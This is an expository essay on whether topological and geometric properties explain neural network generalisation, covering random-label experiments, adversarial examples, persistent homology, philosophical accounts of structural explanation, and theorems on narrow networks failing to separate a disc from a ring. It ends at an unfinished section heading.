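# Topological and geometric explanations of neural network generalisation

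## What is to be explained, and which shapes are said to explain it?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An input passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the values it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss, which measures how badly the network does on a fixed set of labelled examples. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent, computes each step from a small random batch of those examples.

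Two facts about how neural networks perform on new data have been hard to explain. Large networks do well on new data even though they have enough weights to memorise their training examples. And networks that do well on new data can still misclassify an image after a change too small for a person to see. One family of proposals tries to explain these facts by a property of shape, such as the number of holes in a cloud of data points, the flatness of a valley in the loss, or the roughness of the path that the weights take during training. None of these properties describes how the network computes its answers. Whether citing one can explain anything is partly a question for the philosophy of explanation.

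### Memorising and generalising

Suppose that examples come from some unknown distribution D, and that a classifier h has been through training on a sample S. Write L_D(h) for the probability that h misclassifies a fresh example from D, and L_S(h) for the share of the training examples that it gets wrong. The generalisation gap is the difference:

gap(h) = L_D(h) − L_S(h)

Researchers cannot compute L_D(h) directly, so they estimate it by the error on test data held back from training. A small gap does not make a classifier good, because one that guesses at random on both the training and test sets also has a gap of about zero.

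The modern form of the puzzle comes from an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. One classifier, a reduced version of the Inception architecture, had 1,649,402 weights, or about 33 per training image. A larger network had 179 per image, according to their conference slides (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2017). With every explicit safeguard against memorising switched off, the small Inception network correctly classified all the training images and 85.75% of the test images, a gap of about 14 percentage points.

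Zhang and colleagues then gave every training image a random label and trained the same network again with the same settings. It fitted the random labels perfectly but scored 9.78% on test images, about what guessing gets with ten classes, so the gap between training and test accuracy was now about 90 points. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. Networks also fitted images made of pure noise. When only some of the labels were random, the training error stayed at zero while the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n points in d dimensions. For 50,000 images of 3,072 colour values each, that is 103,072 weights.

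Classical learning theory explains a small gap between training error and true error by the limited capacity of the set of functions from which the learner chooses. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) lay out the reasoning in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. If the set has limited capacity, meaning roughly that it is not flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels, then on a large enough sample the two errors are close for every function in the set at once, and so also for the one that training picks. A set of functions that can fit random labels on the whole training sample gives no such assurance. Considering only the functions that training can reach does not avoid the problem, because the same training procedure produced the random-label networks and so does reach functions that merely memorise.

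A second difficulty arises when the labels are noisy. If even the best possible classifier errs with probability q, a network with zero training error has a generalisation gap of at least q, however much data it has seen. No bound that shrinks to zero as the data grow can hold for such a network. The classical theorems are still true, but they do not apply here because their conditions are not met.

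The experiment also constrains any replacement explanation. The networks trained on true and random labels had the same architecture, number of weights and optimiser, so none of these can account for the difference between a gap of 14 points and one of 90. Perfect fit cannot account for it either. Zhang and colleagues also trained a plain fully connected network with 1,735,178 weights, slightly more than the small Inception network, and it fitted every true training label but got only 52.39% of the test images right. Whatever explains generalisation has to vary with both the data and the architecture. That is a good reason to look for differences, possibly in shape, between trained networks or between training runs.

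### Small changes that fool a network

The other fact is that neural networks have adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly, and usually imperceptibly, so that the network misclassifies them. This finding goes back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given an image x that the network f classifies correctly and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r (in straight-line length) such that f(x + r) = l and every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. The exact minimum is hard to compute, so they approximated it by numerical optimisation. They found an adversarial example for every network they studied and every image they tried. In one set made for the image classifier AlexNet, the network classified all the altered pictures as ostriches, and the average distortion was about 0.0065.

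Random noise does much less damage than adversarial changes. One network for handwritten digits had a test error of 1.64%. Adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused a 5% error rate. So the directions that cause errors are rare, but a search finds them easily.

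Three more observations limit what could count as an explanation. Adversarial examples made for one network sometimes fool another, although at these minimal sizes the rate varied from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of models. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) stresses that linear classifiers have the same weakness, so depth has little to do with it. Untrained networks can also be vulnerable. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that, under some conditions on depth, width and activation function, convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples very close to a typical input, and that a single gradient step finds them.

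The generalisation gap is an average over the whole distribution, whereas an adversarial example concerns the worst case near one point. The digit network above did well on average but very badly in the worst case, and a property of shape that explains why it generalises may be unrelated to its vulnerability to adversarial examples.

### Five things that have a shape

The claim that "the topology of the network" matters could be about at least five different objects. To have a shape in the relevant sense, an object needs points and usually a distance between them.

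| Object | What a point is | What distance means |
|---|---|---|
| The data inside the network | the list of values that one input produces at a given layer | usually the straight-line distance between two such lists |
| The network as a graph | one neuron | a number derived from the weight of a connection, or from how differently two neurons respond to the same inputs |
| The training path | the full set of weights at one step of training | straight-line distance between weight settings, or a distance that depends on the training data |
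| The loss landscape | any possible setting of the weights, visited or not | straight-line distance between weight settings, with the loss as height |
| The decision boundary | an input for which two classes tie for first place | distance between inputs, either straight-line or the largest change to any one pixel |

Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020), in *Topology of deep neural networks*, studied the data as it passes through the network. In one of their examples, a ReLU network learns to tell five discs from the rest of a square. The discs start as five separate pieces and become four after a few layers, then two, and finally one. The shape of the data therefore changes from layer to layer, and it depends on the inputs as much as on the weights.

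A graph built from weights alone, by contrast, contains no data. *Persistent Homology Captures the Generalization of Neural Networks Without A Validation Set* (2021) uses such a graph, with neither inputs nor activations. The weights can't serve directly as distances, because a larger weight means a stronger connection, and strongly connected neurons should count as close. According to the survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023), a common solution is to rank the connections from heaviest to lightest and use the rank as the distance, with infinity for pairs of neurons that have no connection. The result may not be a true metric, since a neuron's distance from itself need not be zero.

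The training path and the loss landscape are defined over the same space, which has one dimension for each weight. The path is the set of weight settings that a particular run visits. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) describes attempts to bound the largest generalisation gap anywhere on that path by some measure of the path's size. The landscape is the loss over every setting, most of which no run visits. Its sublevel set at height c contains all settings with loss at or below c. If the landscape were flooded to height c, the sublevel set would be everything under water. At a low c, this could be one lake or several separate ones. Mode connectivity is the existence of a low-loss path between two separately trained networks, which means that both networks lie in the same lake.

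The last of the five objects is the decision boundary, which separates regions of input space that receive different answers. An adversarial example lies close to an ordinary input but on the other side of the boundary. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, estimated the amount of boundary in chosen regions of input space. On image tasks, convolutional networks with less boundary classified more accurately, but for fully connected networks the relation was less stable from task to task. The boundary and the labels on its two sides determine every answer the classifier gives, so the boundary is the most obviously relevant of the five objects, but an explanation that cites it risks restating the classifier's behaviour in geometric terms. An explanation based on weights or training paths avoids this risk, but researchers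 then have to show how the shape of a path relates to the answers.

### Topology, geometry and what stays the same

A geometric property depends on distances, angles, volumes or curvature. A topological property is unchanged by any continuous deformation, such as stretching or bending without tearing or gluing. Betti numbers count a shape's connected pieces and holes, which are topological properties. β₀ is the number of pieces, β₁ the number of unfilled loops and β₂ the number of enclosed voids, while higher Betti numbers count higher-dimensional holes. A circle has β₀ = 1 and β₁ = 1. A hollow sphere has Betti numbers (1, 0, 1), with one piece, one void and no unfilled loops, because any loop drawn on it can shrink to a point. The surface of a doughnut has (1, 2, 1), with one loop around the hole and one around the tube.

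People often call such numbers "invariant", but the word has no meaning until they specify the transformations. Stretching a circle of radius 1 horizontally by a factor of 3 produces an ellipse that is still one piece with one hole. The curvature, however, changes from 1 everywhere to 3 at the left and right ends and 1/9 at the top and bottom. A rotation would have preserved the curvature as well. In general, the more transformations one allows, the fewer properties stay the same under all of them.

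Naitzat and colleagues compare ReLU with the hyperbolic tangent, an older activation function that squeezes each value smoothly into the range from −1 to 1. In exact arithmetic the hyperbolic tangent neither tears nor glues, so it cannot change the number of holes in the data. ReLU can, because it sends every negative value to zero, which glues together points that were apart. A weight matrix that flattens the data into fewer dimensions may also glue points together, whichever activation follows. The number of holes is therefore invariant under some layers but not others. In the experiments, the hyperbolic-tangent networks did reduce the number of holes, though more slowly than the ReLU networks. Naitzat and colleagues attribute this reduction to rounding in the computer.

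Geometric properties have a different problem, which is that they may change when nothing of interest does. Zhang and colleagues studied linear classifiers of handwritten digits, where gradient descent often finds the shortest weight vector that fits the training data. On raw pixels this vector had length 220 and the test error was 1.2%. After a standard transformation of the images, the length rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%. They concluded that short weights do not predict good generalisation. This is correct but incomplete, because length depends on units. If every pixel value is multiplied by ten, the weights that give the same predictions are a tenth as long. The lengths 220 and 390 belong to different coordinate systems, and a fair test would need a quantity that stays the same under every change of coordinates that preserves the predictions.

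### Persistent homology by hand

Topologically, a finite set of points consists of separate pieces, one per point, with no holes, even when the points are scattered around a circle. Persistent homology recovers the circular shape by joining points that lie within a distance t of each other and recording how the pieces and holes change as t grows. The usual rule, called Vietoris–Rips, adds an edge, triangle or tetrahedron as soon as all its corners lie within t of one another.

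The points A, B, C and D are the corners, in order, of a square with sides of length 1 and diagonals of length √2, about 1.414.

For t below 1 nothing joins up. There are four pieces and no loop.

At t = 1 all four sides are added at once. They join the four pieces into one and enclose an empty middle, so β₀ = 1 and β₁ = 1. In the underlying algebra, a loop is a chain of edges whose end points cancel when counted modulo 2. The edges AB, BC, CD and DA form a loop because each corner is an end point of exactly two of them. There are no triangles yet that could fill it.

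At t = √2 the two diagonals enter, along with all four triangles on the corners. The edges of triangles ABC and ACD add up to AB, BC, CD, DA and two copies of the diagonal AC. The two copies cancel, leaving the loop, which is now the boundary of a filled region and no longer counts as a hole. The four triangles alone would form a hollow shell, but the solid tetrahedron enters at the same t, so no void appears.

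The record of all this is a barcode, one bar for each piece or hole. Picture a horizontal axis for t. Four bars begin at 0. Three of them stop at 1, where their pieces merge into the fourth, and the fourth runs on without end. Below these lies a single short bar for the loop, from 1 to about 1.414. (The lengths of the three finite bars on top add up to 3, the simplest case of the lifetime sums that appear in some bounds for training paths, alongside a related persistent homology dimension.)

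If the square is stretched to three times its width, two pairs of corners merge at t = 1, all four join at t = 3, and the loop lasts only from 3 to √10, about 3.162. Its bar shrinks from 0.41 to 0.16. So although persistent homology counts topological features, the barcode is geometric. It stays the same under rotations and shifts but not under stretching, and any result based on bar lengths depends on the choice of distance. The barcode is stable under small movements of the points, however. If no point moves by more than ε, no distance between two points changes by more than 2ε, and the ends of the bars move by at most 2ε.

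The same method works for a loss landscape, with height c in place of t. Suppose a loss has two valleys, with floors at 0.1 and 0.2, and the lowest pass between them is at 0.5. As c rises, the sublevel set gains one piece at 0.1 and another at 0.2, and the two merge at 0.5. By convention, the younger piece ends when they merge, so its bar runs from 0.2 to 0.5. The bar's length is the height one has to climb from the floor of the shallower valley to leave it.

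A barcode can detect separate clusters, loops and voids, and the scales at which they exist. It doesn't record where a feature lies, and quite different point sets can share a barcode. It also misses bumps. Ballester and colleagues show a classifier in which outliers in the training data have pushed the decision regions into odd bulges. The usual topological tools miss these bulges, though they do detect the extra island that appears in another region. Short bars may come from real structure or from noise in the sample, so interpreting them takes judgement. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of points. Four points give at most 15 corners, edges, triangles and tetrahedra to track, but 30 points can give over a billion such combinations, so researchers normally stop at loops or small voids.

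The most serious problem is high dimension, because networks have high-dimensional inputs, activations and weights. If points are chosen at random in a unit cube with 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value of a CIFAR-10 image, the distance between two of them averages about 22.6, with a standard deviation of only 0.24. Since nearly all pairs are about equally far apart, pieces merge at almost the same scale and loops fill soon after they form. Burfitt and colleagues therefore argue that persistent homology generally fails to give meaningful measurements in such spaces, which is part of their case for measuring boundary volume instead. Real images are far from randomly distributed, however, and when data lie close to a low-dimensional surface, the method can still find that surface's holes. Each study has to establish whether its activations or weights lie close to such a surface.

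## When does citing a structural property explain anything?

Philosophers of science have argued about structural explanations mostly with examples from biology, neuroscience and everyday life, but their standard example is the bridges of Königsberg. In the eighteenth century the city had seven bridges joining four land masses, and people wondered whether a walk could cross every bridge exactly once. Nobody found such a walk, and Leonhard Euler proved that none exists.

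A walker who passes through a land mass uses two of its bridges, one to arrive and one to leave. A walk that crosses every bridge exactly once must therefore start or end at any land mass with an odd number of bridges. Königsberg had four of these, one with five bridges and three with three each. A walk has only one start and one end, so no such walk was possible there. In general, a connected network allows such a walk exactly when zero or two of its nodes have an odd number of connections.

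Whether the walk is possible depends only on which land masses each bridge joins, not on the walker or the bridges' length or material. Stretching or rebuilding the bridges preserves this pattern as long as their ends stay on the same land masses. The pattern also makes a difference to whether the walk is possible, because removing any one of the seven bridges would have left exactly two land masses with an odd number of bridges, which would have allowed it. War and rebuilding later changed the layout, and the city, now called Kaliningrad, does allow such a walk.

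Most people accept Euler's argument as an explanation even though it cites no cause of anyone's failure. Philosophers disagree about what makes it explanatory, so they also disagree about which other cases resemble it.

### Explanation by constraint, and its reversal

Marc Lange argues that mathematical facts explain by constraint. They are more necessary than any causal law, so they limit what can happen whatever the causes are. Craver and Povich (2017), in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations*, set out his account and examples before criticising them. In one example, Mary cannot share 23 whole strawberries equally among three children because 3 does not divide 23. In another, Terry cannot untie his shoelace because it contains a trefoil knot, which pulling and bending cannot undo.

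A double pendulum, in which one rod hangs from the end of another, can balance in at least four positions. Two angles fix its position, so the set of all positions has the shape of a doughnut's surface. The pendulum balances where its potential energy is stationary. A smooth energy function on a closed surface has, apart from degenerate cases, at least as many stationary points as the sum of the surface's Betti numbers, which for the doughnut is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The four positions are both rods down, both up, and the two with one up and one down. Changing the weights or lengths of the rods doesn't bring the number below four.

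Of all ways to divide a flat area into equal cells, hexagons need the least wall. For Lange, this constraint explains why honeybees use at least as much wax as a hexagonal comb requires, but not why the cells are hexagonal, for which he accepts a causal explanation. The constraint sets only a lower limit, so bees that wasted wax would not violate it.

Craver and Povich object that the same mathematics supports the reverse inference equally well. If Marta walked through a city and crossed each bridge exactly once, then zero or two of its land masses have an odd number of bridges. But her walk doesn't explain the layout, which is better explained by the decisions of the city's officials. Similarly, if Mary shared her strawberries equally among three children, then she didn't have 23, but the sharing doesn't explain why she had some other number.

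This directionality problem resembles an older one about a flagpole. One can calculate the length of the shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun, or calculate the height from the shadow, but only the first calculation explains anything. In Euler's case, "if more than two land masses are odd, there is no walk" is logically equivalent to "if there is a walk, no more than two are odd". Both are mathematically necessary, so necessity can't be why only one of them is explanatory. Craver and Povich conclude that the direction comes from facts about the world, such as what causes what or what is made of what. They think most scientific explanations draw on both these facts and mathematics.

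Povich (2020), in *Modality and constitution in distinctively mathematical explanations*, discusses Lange's reply that in a genuine case, people understand the empirical fact as part of the task or arrangement that the question is about. Someone who asks why Marta failed to cross these bridges takes their layout for granted, whereas someone who asks why the city has this layout does not take Marta's walk for granted. This blocks the reversal, but it makes the direction of explanation depend on how people understand a question, which is odd if the aim was to find out what the world is like.

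### Food webs, barometers and interventions

Philippe Huneman brought this kind of explanation into biology in 2010. Ross (2020), in *Distinguishing topological and causal explanation*, describes one of Huneman's main cases, the stability of ecosystems. Each species is a node, and two species are connected if one preys on the other. Some of these webs are scale-free, meaning that a few species have very many connections and most have very few. If a random species goes extinct in a scale-free web, it will probably be one with few connections, and the web will probably survive its loss. In a web without this structure, a random extinction is more likely to remove a well-connected species and cause other extinctions.

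Huneman considers this explanation non-causal. He argues that a shape is not something that happens in time, and that the result is the same whether A eats B or B eats A. He explains only why the web is stable against random extinctions, and a web that lost its best-connected species first would fare much worse. He does not always treat topology and mechanisms as rivals. *Diversifying the picture of explanations in biological sciences* (Huneman, 2018) looks at how scientists combine the two, for instance when a topology constrains a mechanism.

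James Woodward's interventionist account of causal explanation offers a way to test such claims. X is a cause of Y if an ideal intervention on X, in given background conditions, would change Y. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing its needle down by hand doesn't cause one, because air pressure affects both the needle and the weather. Air pressure is a confounder, and setting the needle by hand removes its influence on the reading. Woodward also allows for non-causal explanations. These must still show what would have been different if the cited facts had been different, but the connection is mathematical. For example, mathematics can show whether removing one of Königsberg's bridges would allow a walk that crosses each remaining bridge exactly once, without anyone having to test it.

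Interventions on a structural property are harder to interpret than interventions on a barometer, because the property can only be changed by changing something else. Changing the number of odd land masses, for example, means building or removing particular bridges, and there are many ways to do that. The choice doesn't matter for Euler's question, because every connected layout with the same number of odd land masses gives the same answer. But if two ways of producing the same value of a property led to different outcomes, the property alone would not determine the outcome, and at least part of the outcome would be due to something else the changes had affected.

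### Kostić's four conditions

Kostić, in *Topological Explanations*, turns these ideas into a definition. One thing's having property F topologically explains why another has property G (the two are often the same system) if and only if four conditions hold:

- The first thing has F, and F is a topological property.
- The second has G, and G is an empirical property.
- If the first had had a different property in place of F, the second would have had a different property in place of G.
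- Citing F answers the question that someone is asking about G.

Kostić's example is the spread of an infection. In a small-world network, a person's contacts tend to know one another, but a few long-range contacts keep the chains between any two people short. Kostić says that the infection would have spread more slowly in a regular network, where people are linked only to near neighbours, or in a random one. The comparison with the regular network is convincing, because its chains are long. The comparison with the random network is doubtful, because random networks have short chains too, and an infection that passes along every contact should cross one about as fast. Claims of this sort can be wrong because they are about what would happen, even though they may sound true by definition.

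The counterfactual condition makes the account explanatory. The condition on F determines only what kind of explanation it is, and Kostić notes that citing a geometric property instead would make it a geometric explanation. The condition about the question determines, among other things, the level of the explanation. For example, when a new offshore wind farm gives mussels somewhere to live, one can ask how much more carbon the mussels' part of the food web recycles, or how much more the entire web recycles.

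Kostić uses "topological" more loosely than mathematicians do. He applies it to any property of a graph that does not depend on how the graph is drawn or labelled, such as the average number of steps between two nodes. Inserting an extra node on an edge changes this average, although the graph, viewed as a space, keeps the same pieces and loops. So some of the properties he calls topological are not preserved under continuous deformation, and results about them don't automatically carry over to Betti numbers.

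The counterfactual condition is also the hardest to meet. Rabiza (2026) applies the schema to neural networks in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks* and points out that a correlation between F and G does not satisfy this condition. Rabiza adds that when intervention is impossible, simulations, converging evidence or a proof may have to take its place.

### The mechanists' challenge

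Many philosophers of biology and neuroscience hold that to explain a phenomenon is to describe its mechanism, the parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for it. Some add that this is how neuroscientists explain things. Kostić and Halffman, in *Mapping Explanatory Language in Neuroscience*, checked this by searching about 2.2 million neuroscience papers from 1990 to 2021 for typical explanatory phrases. Mechanistic language was abundant, but a significant and growing literature also used topological language. This is good evidence about how neuroscientists write, but it doesn't show whether the topological explanations are any good.

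Craver (2016), in *The Explanatory Power of Network Models*, argues that whether a network model explains depends on what one wants to explain, how the model applies to the system and which relations count as explanatory. According to Kostić and Khalifa, in *Decoupling Topological Explanations from Mechanisms*, Craver's main counterexample is functional connectivity, a graph of the brain in which an edge means only that two signals rise and fall together. The nodes may be convenient patches of tissue rather than working parts. Craver compares such a graph to a barometer because it provides evidence about the brain without explaining what the brain does.

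Helling, Petkov and Kalitzin (2019) used scalp electrodes to record signals from epilepsy patients who were starting or tapering off a drug. The average correlation between signals, a measure of synchrony, fell in patients who responded well and rose in those who responded badly. Kostić takes excessive synchrony to explain why seizures are likely. But the drug might lower synchrony and the risk of seizures separately. A computer model gives some support to Kostić's reading, since the link between synchrony and seizures held whichever of two underlying parameters drove the synchrony. Still, Craver's comparison with the barometer applies, because nobody altered the patients' synchrony and nothing else, and we cannot determine from the measurements alone which account is right.

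Kostić and Khalifa are prepared to give up cases like this one. They suggest that defenders of topological explanation could require the nodes and edges to stand for real parts and interactions, and argue that some explanations that meet this requirement are still not mechanistic. In macaque monkeys, some areas of the cortex are active together although no nerve fibres connect them directly. Adachi and colleagues (2011) asked why these indirect links contribute as much as they do to the overall pattern of correlated activity. They simulated thousands of random networks. Some had the same frequency of three-node patterns as the macaque's anatomical network but differed from it in other respects, such as clustering. Others matched it in those respects but differed in the frequency of three-node patterns. The first group reproduced the macaque result far better.

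Kostić and Khalifa argue that this explanation is not mechanistic, mainly because, in the model, changing three-node patterns in parts of the network with no causal connection to the indirect links would still change the outcome. They contrast this with the worm *C. elegans*, whose small-world nervous system is said to explain how efficiently information spreads through it. In the worm, the nodes are neurons and the edges are the junctions between them, so the explanation is both topological and mechanistic.

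The simulations show an association, which does not by itself establish the direction of explanation. Kostić and Khalifa therefore adopt the working principle that anatomy explains correlated activity unless there is evidence to the contrary, partly because interventions on neurons and synapses are easier to conceive of than interventions on correlations. The principle is sensible, but adopting it concedes a good deal to the mechanists, who had always said that physical facts determine the direction.

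Kostić also summarises the more general reply that he and Khalifa give to the directionality problem. Often the reversed argument fails because it does not cite a topological property. A patient's risk of seizures, for instance, is not a property of a graph. (This shows only that the reversal is not a *topological* explanation. It could still be another kind of explanation.) In other cases, including the macaque one, they argue that the original counterfactual is true and its reversal is false. If neither point rules out the reversal, the question being asked may still do so.

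Neither helps with Königsberg. The number of odd land masses and the existence of a walk are both properties of the graph, and the simple counterfactuals are true in both directions. The direction then depends on what people want to know, as it does in Lange's reply. Someone who asks why exactly two land masses in Kaliningrad have an odd number of bridges presumably wants some history of urban planning rather than a theorem. *Non-causal Explanations of Social and Biological Networks* (Kostić and Pincock, 2026) defends two ways to make sense of a network explanation, one based on facts in the world and the other pragmatic. So even philosophers who accept non-causal explanations have not settled where the direction of those explanations comes from.

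### Is the link a theorem or an experimental finding?

Ross thinks philosophers have been wrong to treat "topological" and "causal" as alternatives. An explanation is topological if it cites a topology. It is also causal if the outcome depends on that topology empirically, but not if the dependence is mathematical, as in the Königsberg bridge problem.

Ross's main example is the immune system. Many different signals converge on one type of cell, the CD4+ T cell, which in turn sets off many different responses. Drawn as a graph, this looks like a bow tie with the T cells at the knot, and disabling them shuts the whole system down. Huneman and other philosophers had called this a non-causal explanation. Ross replies that the knot is the weak point because everything that flows from the inputs to the outputs has to pass through it, which would be true even if another cell had more connections.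 Seeing this requires knowing the direction of the arrows, and the arrows represent causes.

She makes the same point about fish species that live in the same water, only one of which has toxic levels of selenium. That species' food chain includes a contaminated prey species, and the other species' food chains do not. How a fish catches its prey is irrelevant, but the pattern of who eats whom is causal.

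Ross's distinction is useful, though less sharp than it looks. Both kinds of explanation have an empirical part and a mathematical part. In the immune case, once the bow tie and its arrows are given, graph theory alone shows that removing the knot cuts every path from input to output. In Euler's case, someone had to observe where Königsberg's bridges were. The difference is that an arrow in the immune graph represents a claim about what would happen if someone intervened, while a bridge in Euler's graph does not. Ross says that the dependence in her causal cases needs further analysis. In practice it helps to ask which step of an explanation is in doubt, because a step that rests on a theorem can fail if the theorem's conditions do not hold, while one that rests on experiments can fail because of a confounder.

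Some philosophers reject non-causal mathematical explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* notes that nearly everyone accepts that mathematics can represent causes, as when it helps explain why Halley's comet returns about every 75 years. Philosophers disagree about whether its role in explanation ever goes beyond this. Kuorikoski, whom Rabiza cites as a dissenter, denies that there are any mathematical explanations. The thesis *Does Topology Provide Sufficient Structure for Non-Causal Explanations?* argues that it does not, because topological explanations rely on idealisations such as continuity and smoothness, which hold in nature only contingently. On this view, topological explanations are really causal.

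The double pendulum partly supports this view. If one hinge jammed before completing a full turn, the set of positions would no longer be a doughnut, and the theorem would not guarantee four points of balance. Whether the hinge jams is a physical fact. The mathematics therefore needs physical premises, which Lange never denied, but it can still do explanatory work once they are in place.

### Four tests for an invariant

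Readers can use much of this without deciding who is right about causes. Three of the four tests below come from the philosophical debate, and the fourth comes from machine learning.

A structural property explains an outcome only if there is reason to think the outcome would have been different had the property been different. A proof can provide that reason if its conditions hold in the case at hand. Bounds need particular care, as the honeycomb example suggests. Suppose a theorem limits a network's generalisation gap to 5 percentage points, and changing some property lowers the limit to 3. If the gap was already 2 points, it may not change at all.

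A structural property explains a network's behaviour only if the behaviour depends on the property. Being able to calculate one from the other doesn't show this. A pole's height can be calculated from the length of its shadow as accurately as the reverse, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. For neural networks, timing sometimes helps establish the direction of dependence. The shape of the training data exists before training, so the network's behaviour cannot have produced it. The direction is harder to establish for a property of the trained network, because the property emerges along with the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

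A confounder, such as longer training or a larger network, might change both the property and the error on new data. The macaque simulations are a reasonable example of how to check for this, since they held one property fixed while others varied, then varied that property while holding the others fixed. Changing the training method and observing that the property and the error both change isn't enough, because a new method may alter many other things too.

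One test is whether the property stays the same when the weights change but the network's function does not. For example, scaling up the weights into a ReLU neuron and scaling down the weights out of it by the same factor can produce a different set of weights that computes exactly the same function. The two networks have the same error on any data, so a quantity that differs between them cannot by itself determine that error. Similarly, redrawing the map of Königsberg at another scale changes every length on the page but not whether a walk can cross each bridge exactly once.

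Any property defined only by the network's outputs passes this last test automatically, even the error on new data, which can't explain itself. Failing the test is a serious problem for a property meant to explain how a finished network behaves, but less so for one meant to explain how training produced that network. Gradient descent acts on the weights, so it can take different steps from two weight settings that compute the same function.

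## Can the shape of the data make a network fail whatever its weights?

For certain combinations of data and network, no weights can separate two classes of data. The proofs rely on where the classes lie and how many units (neurons) each layer has. In these cases, longer training or a better optimiser can't help.

### One class in the middle of a line

The simplest example comes from a blog post, *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (Olah, 2014). Each input is a single number x. Class A is the interval from −1/3 to 1/3. Class B lies on both sides of it, from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1.

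If every hidden layer has just one unit, each layer computes φ(wx + b), where φ is the activation function. ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent are both monotone, meaning that they never fall as their input rises. Depending on the sign of w, each layer's output therefore either never falls or never rises as its input rises, and the same is true of any chain of layers. Suppose the network chooses a class by comparing the chain's output, f(x), with a threshold t. Since 0 lies between −2/3 and 2/3, f(0) lies between f(−2/3) and f(2/3). If those two values are on the same side of t, f(0) is too, so the network puts 0, which belongs to A, in the same class as the two B points.

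So a threshold can only divide the line into two parts, however many layers the network has. If the inputs are spread evenly over the three intervals, the best such network gets a quarter of them wrong, because it has to misclassify one side of B.

Two ReLU units in the same layer are enough to separate A from B. One computes ReLU(x), the other computes ReLU(−x), and their sum is |x|. Since |x| is at most 1/3 on A and at least 2/3 on B, a threshold of 1/2 separates them. Geometrically, the layer folds the line at zero into an L shape in the plane, with A around the corner and B further out along the arms, so a straight line can separate them.

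A smooth activation can do the same by bending the line instead of folding it. In Olah's solution, one unit switches on at x = −1/2 and the other at x = 1/2, and an input belongs to A if only the first is on. For example, with the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the difference σ(20x + 10) − σ(20x − 10) is at least 0.96 on A and at most 0.04 on B.

The proof depends on monotone activations. GELU, which is common in language models, is not monotone because it dips slightly below zero before it rises. A single GELU unit with input 1.25x − 0.875 separates A from B, since its output stays below −0.12 on A and above −0.08 on B.

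### A disc inside a ring

In the two-dimensional version, class A is a disc of radius 1/3 and class B is a ring around it, between radii 2/3 and 1. Olah argues that a network with an activation such as the hyperbolic tangent cannot separate the two classes unless some layer has at least three units.

In a network whose layers each have two units, a layer with an invertible weight matrix deforms the plane without tearing it or gluing points together, so the ring still encloses the disc afterwards. The network's last step is to divide the plane with a straight line, which cannot separate the classes because any line with the whole ring on one side has the disc on that side too. If a weight matrix is not invertible, the layer flattens the plane onto a line or a point. Because the ring surrounds the disc, some points of both classes then land on the same spot, and no later layer can separate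 them. One network that Olah trained on these data got stuck at about 80% accuracy.

This argument leaves out ReLU, which does glue points together. Johnson (2018), in *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators*, proved a more general theorem that includes it. The conditions are:

- The input has n dimensions, with n at least 2, and no hidden layer has more than n units.
- Each layer receives values only from the layer before it.
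- The activation function is uniformly continuous, and continuous one-to-one functions can come as close to it as one likes, everywhere at once.

Sigmoid functions meet the last condition because they are already one-to-one. ReLU meets it because giving its flat half a very slight slope makes it one-to-one. The condition rules out GELU, which falls and then rises, because a continuous one-to-one function on the line always rises or always falls.

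A level set is the set of all inputs that give the same output, such as a decision boundary. By Johnson's theorem, a network of this kind, at any depth, cannot approximate a function if one of its level sets has a bounded piece. Here, "approximate" means to come within any chosen tolerance on any bounded region. For the disc and the ring, a function that is below t on one class and above t on the other must equal t somewhere in the gap between them. The piece of the level set in the gap can't cross either class, so it stays there and is bounded, which means that two units per layer are too few.

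The proof has three steps. Johnson first replaces the network with a very similar one by adding idle units until every layer has exactly n, adjusting the weights until every weight matrix is invertible, and swapping the activation for a one-to-one function close to it.

In the new network, everything up to the last hidden layer is continuous and one-to-one. It squeezes all of n-dimensional space into an open region, which excludes its own edge. The output is constant along flat slices of this region, which are lines when n = 2. Each slice approaches the region's edge without reaching it, and points near the edge come from distant inputs. So every piece of every level set extends to infinity.

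The last step shows that approximation can't create a bounded piece of a level set. If the target function had such a piece, there would be a band around it where the function stays away from the value t. A network that closely approximated the target would have a level set that starts in the area enclosed by the band, crosses the band and extends to infinity. At the crossing, the network's output would be too far from the target's.

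Johnson also trained two small networks on a central cluster surrounded by a ring. The first had twelve units in six layers of two, and its decision boundary left a narrow corridor from the centre to the outside. The second had only three units, in a single layer, and its boundary completely enclosed the cluster.

Three ReLU units can separate the disc from the ring if their weight vectors have length 1 and point in three directions 120 degrees apart, with no constant terms, and their outputs are added. For a point at distance d from the centre, the sum lies between about 0.866d and d. It is less than 0.34 on the disc and more than 0.57 on the ring, so a threshold of 0.45 separates them, with a hexagon as the boundary.

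The theorem also depends on its condition on connections, and does not apply if every unit receives the original input in addition to the previous layer's output. Johnson cites a result by Rojas that such networks can separate any two classes of discrete points with only one unit per layer.

### Enclosure matters more than dimension

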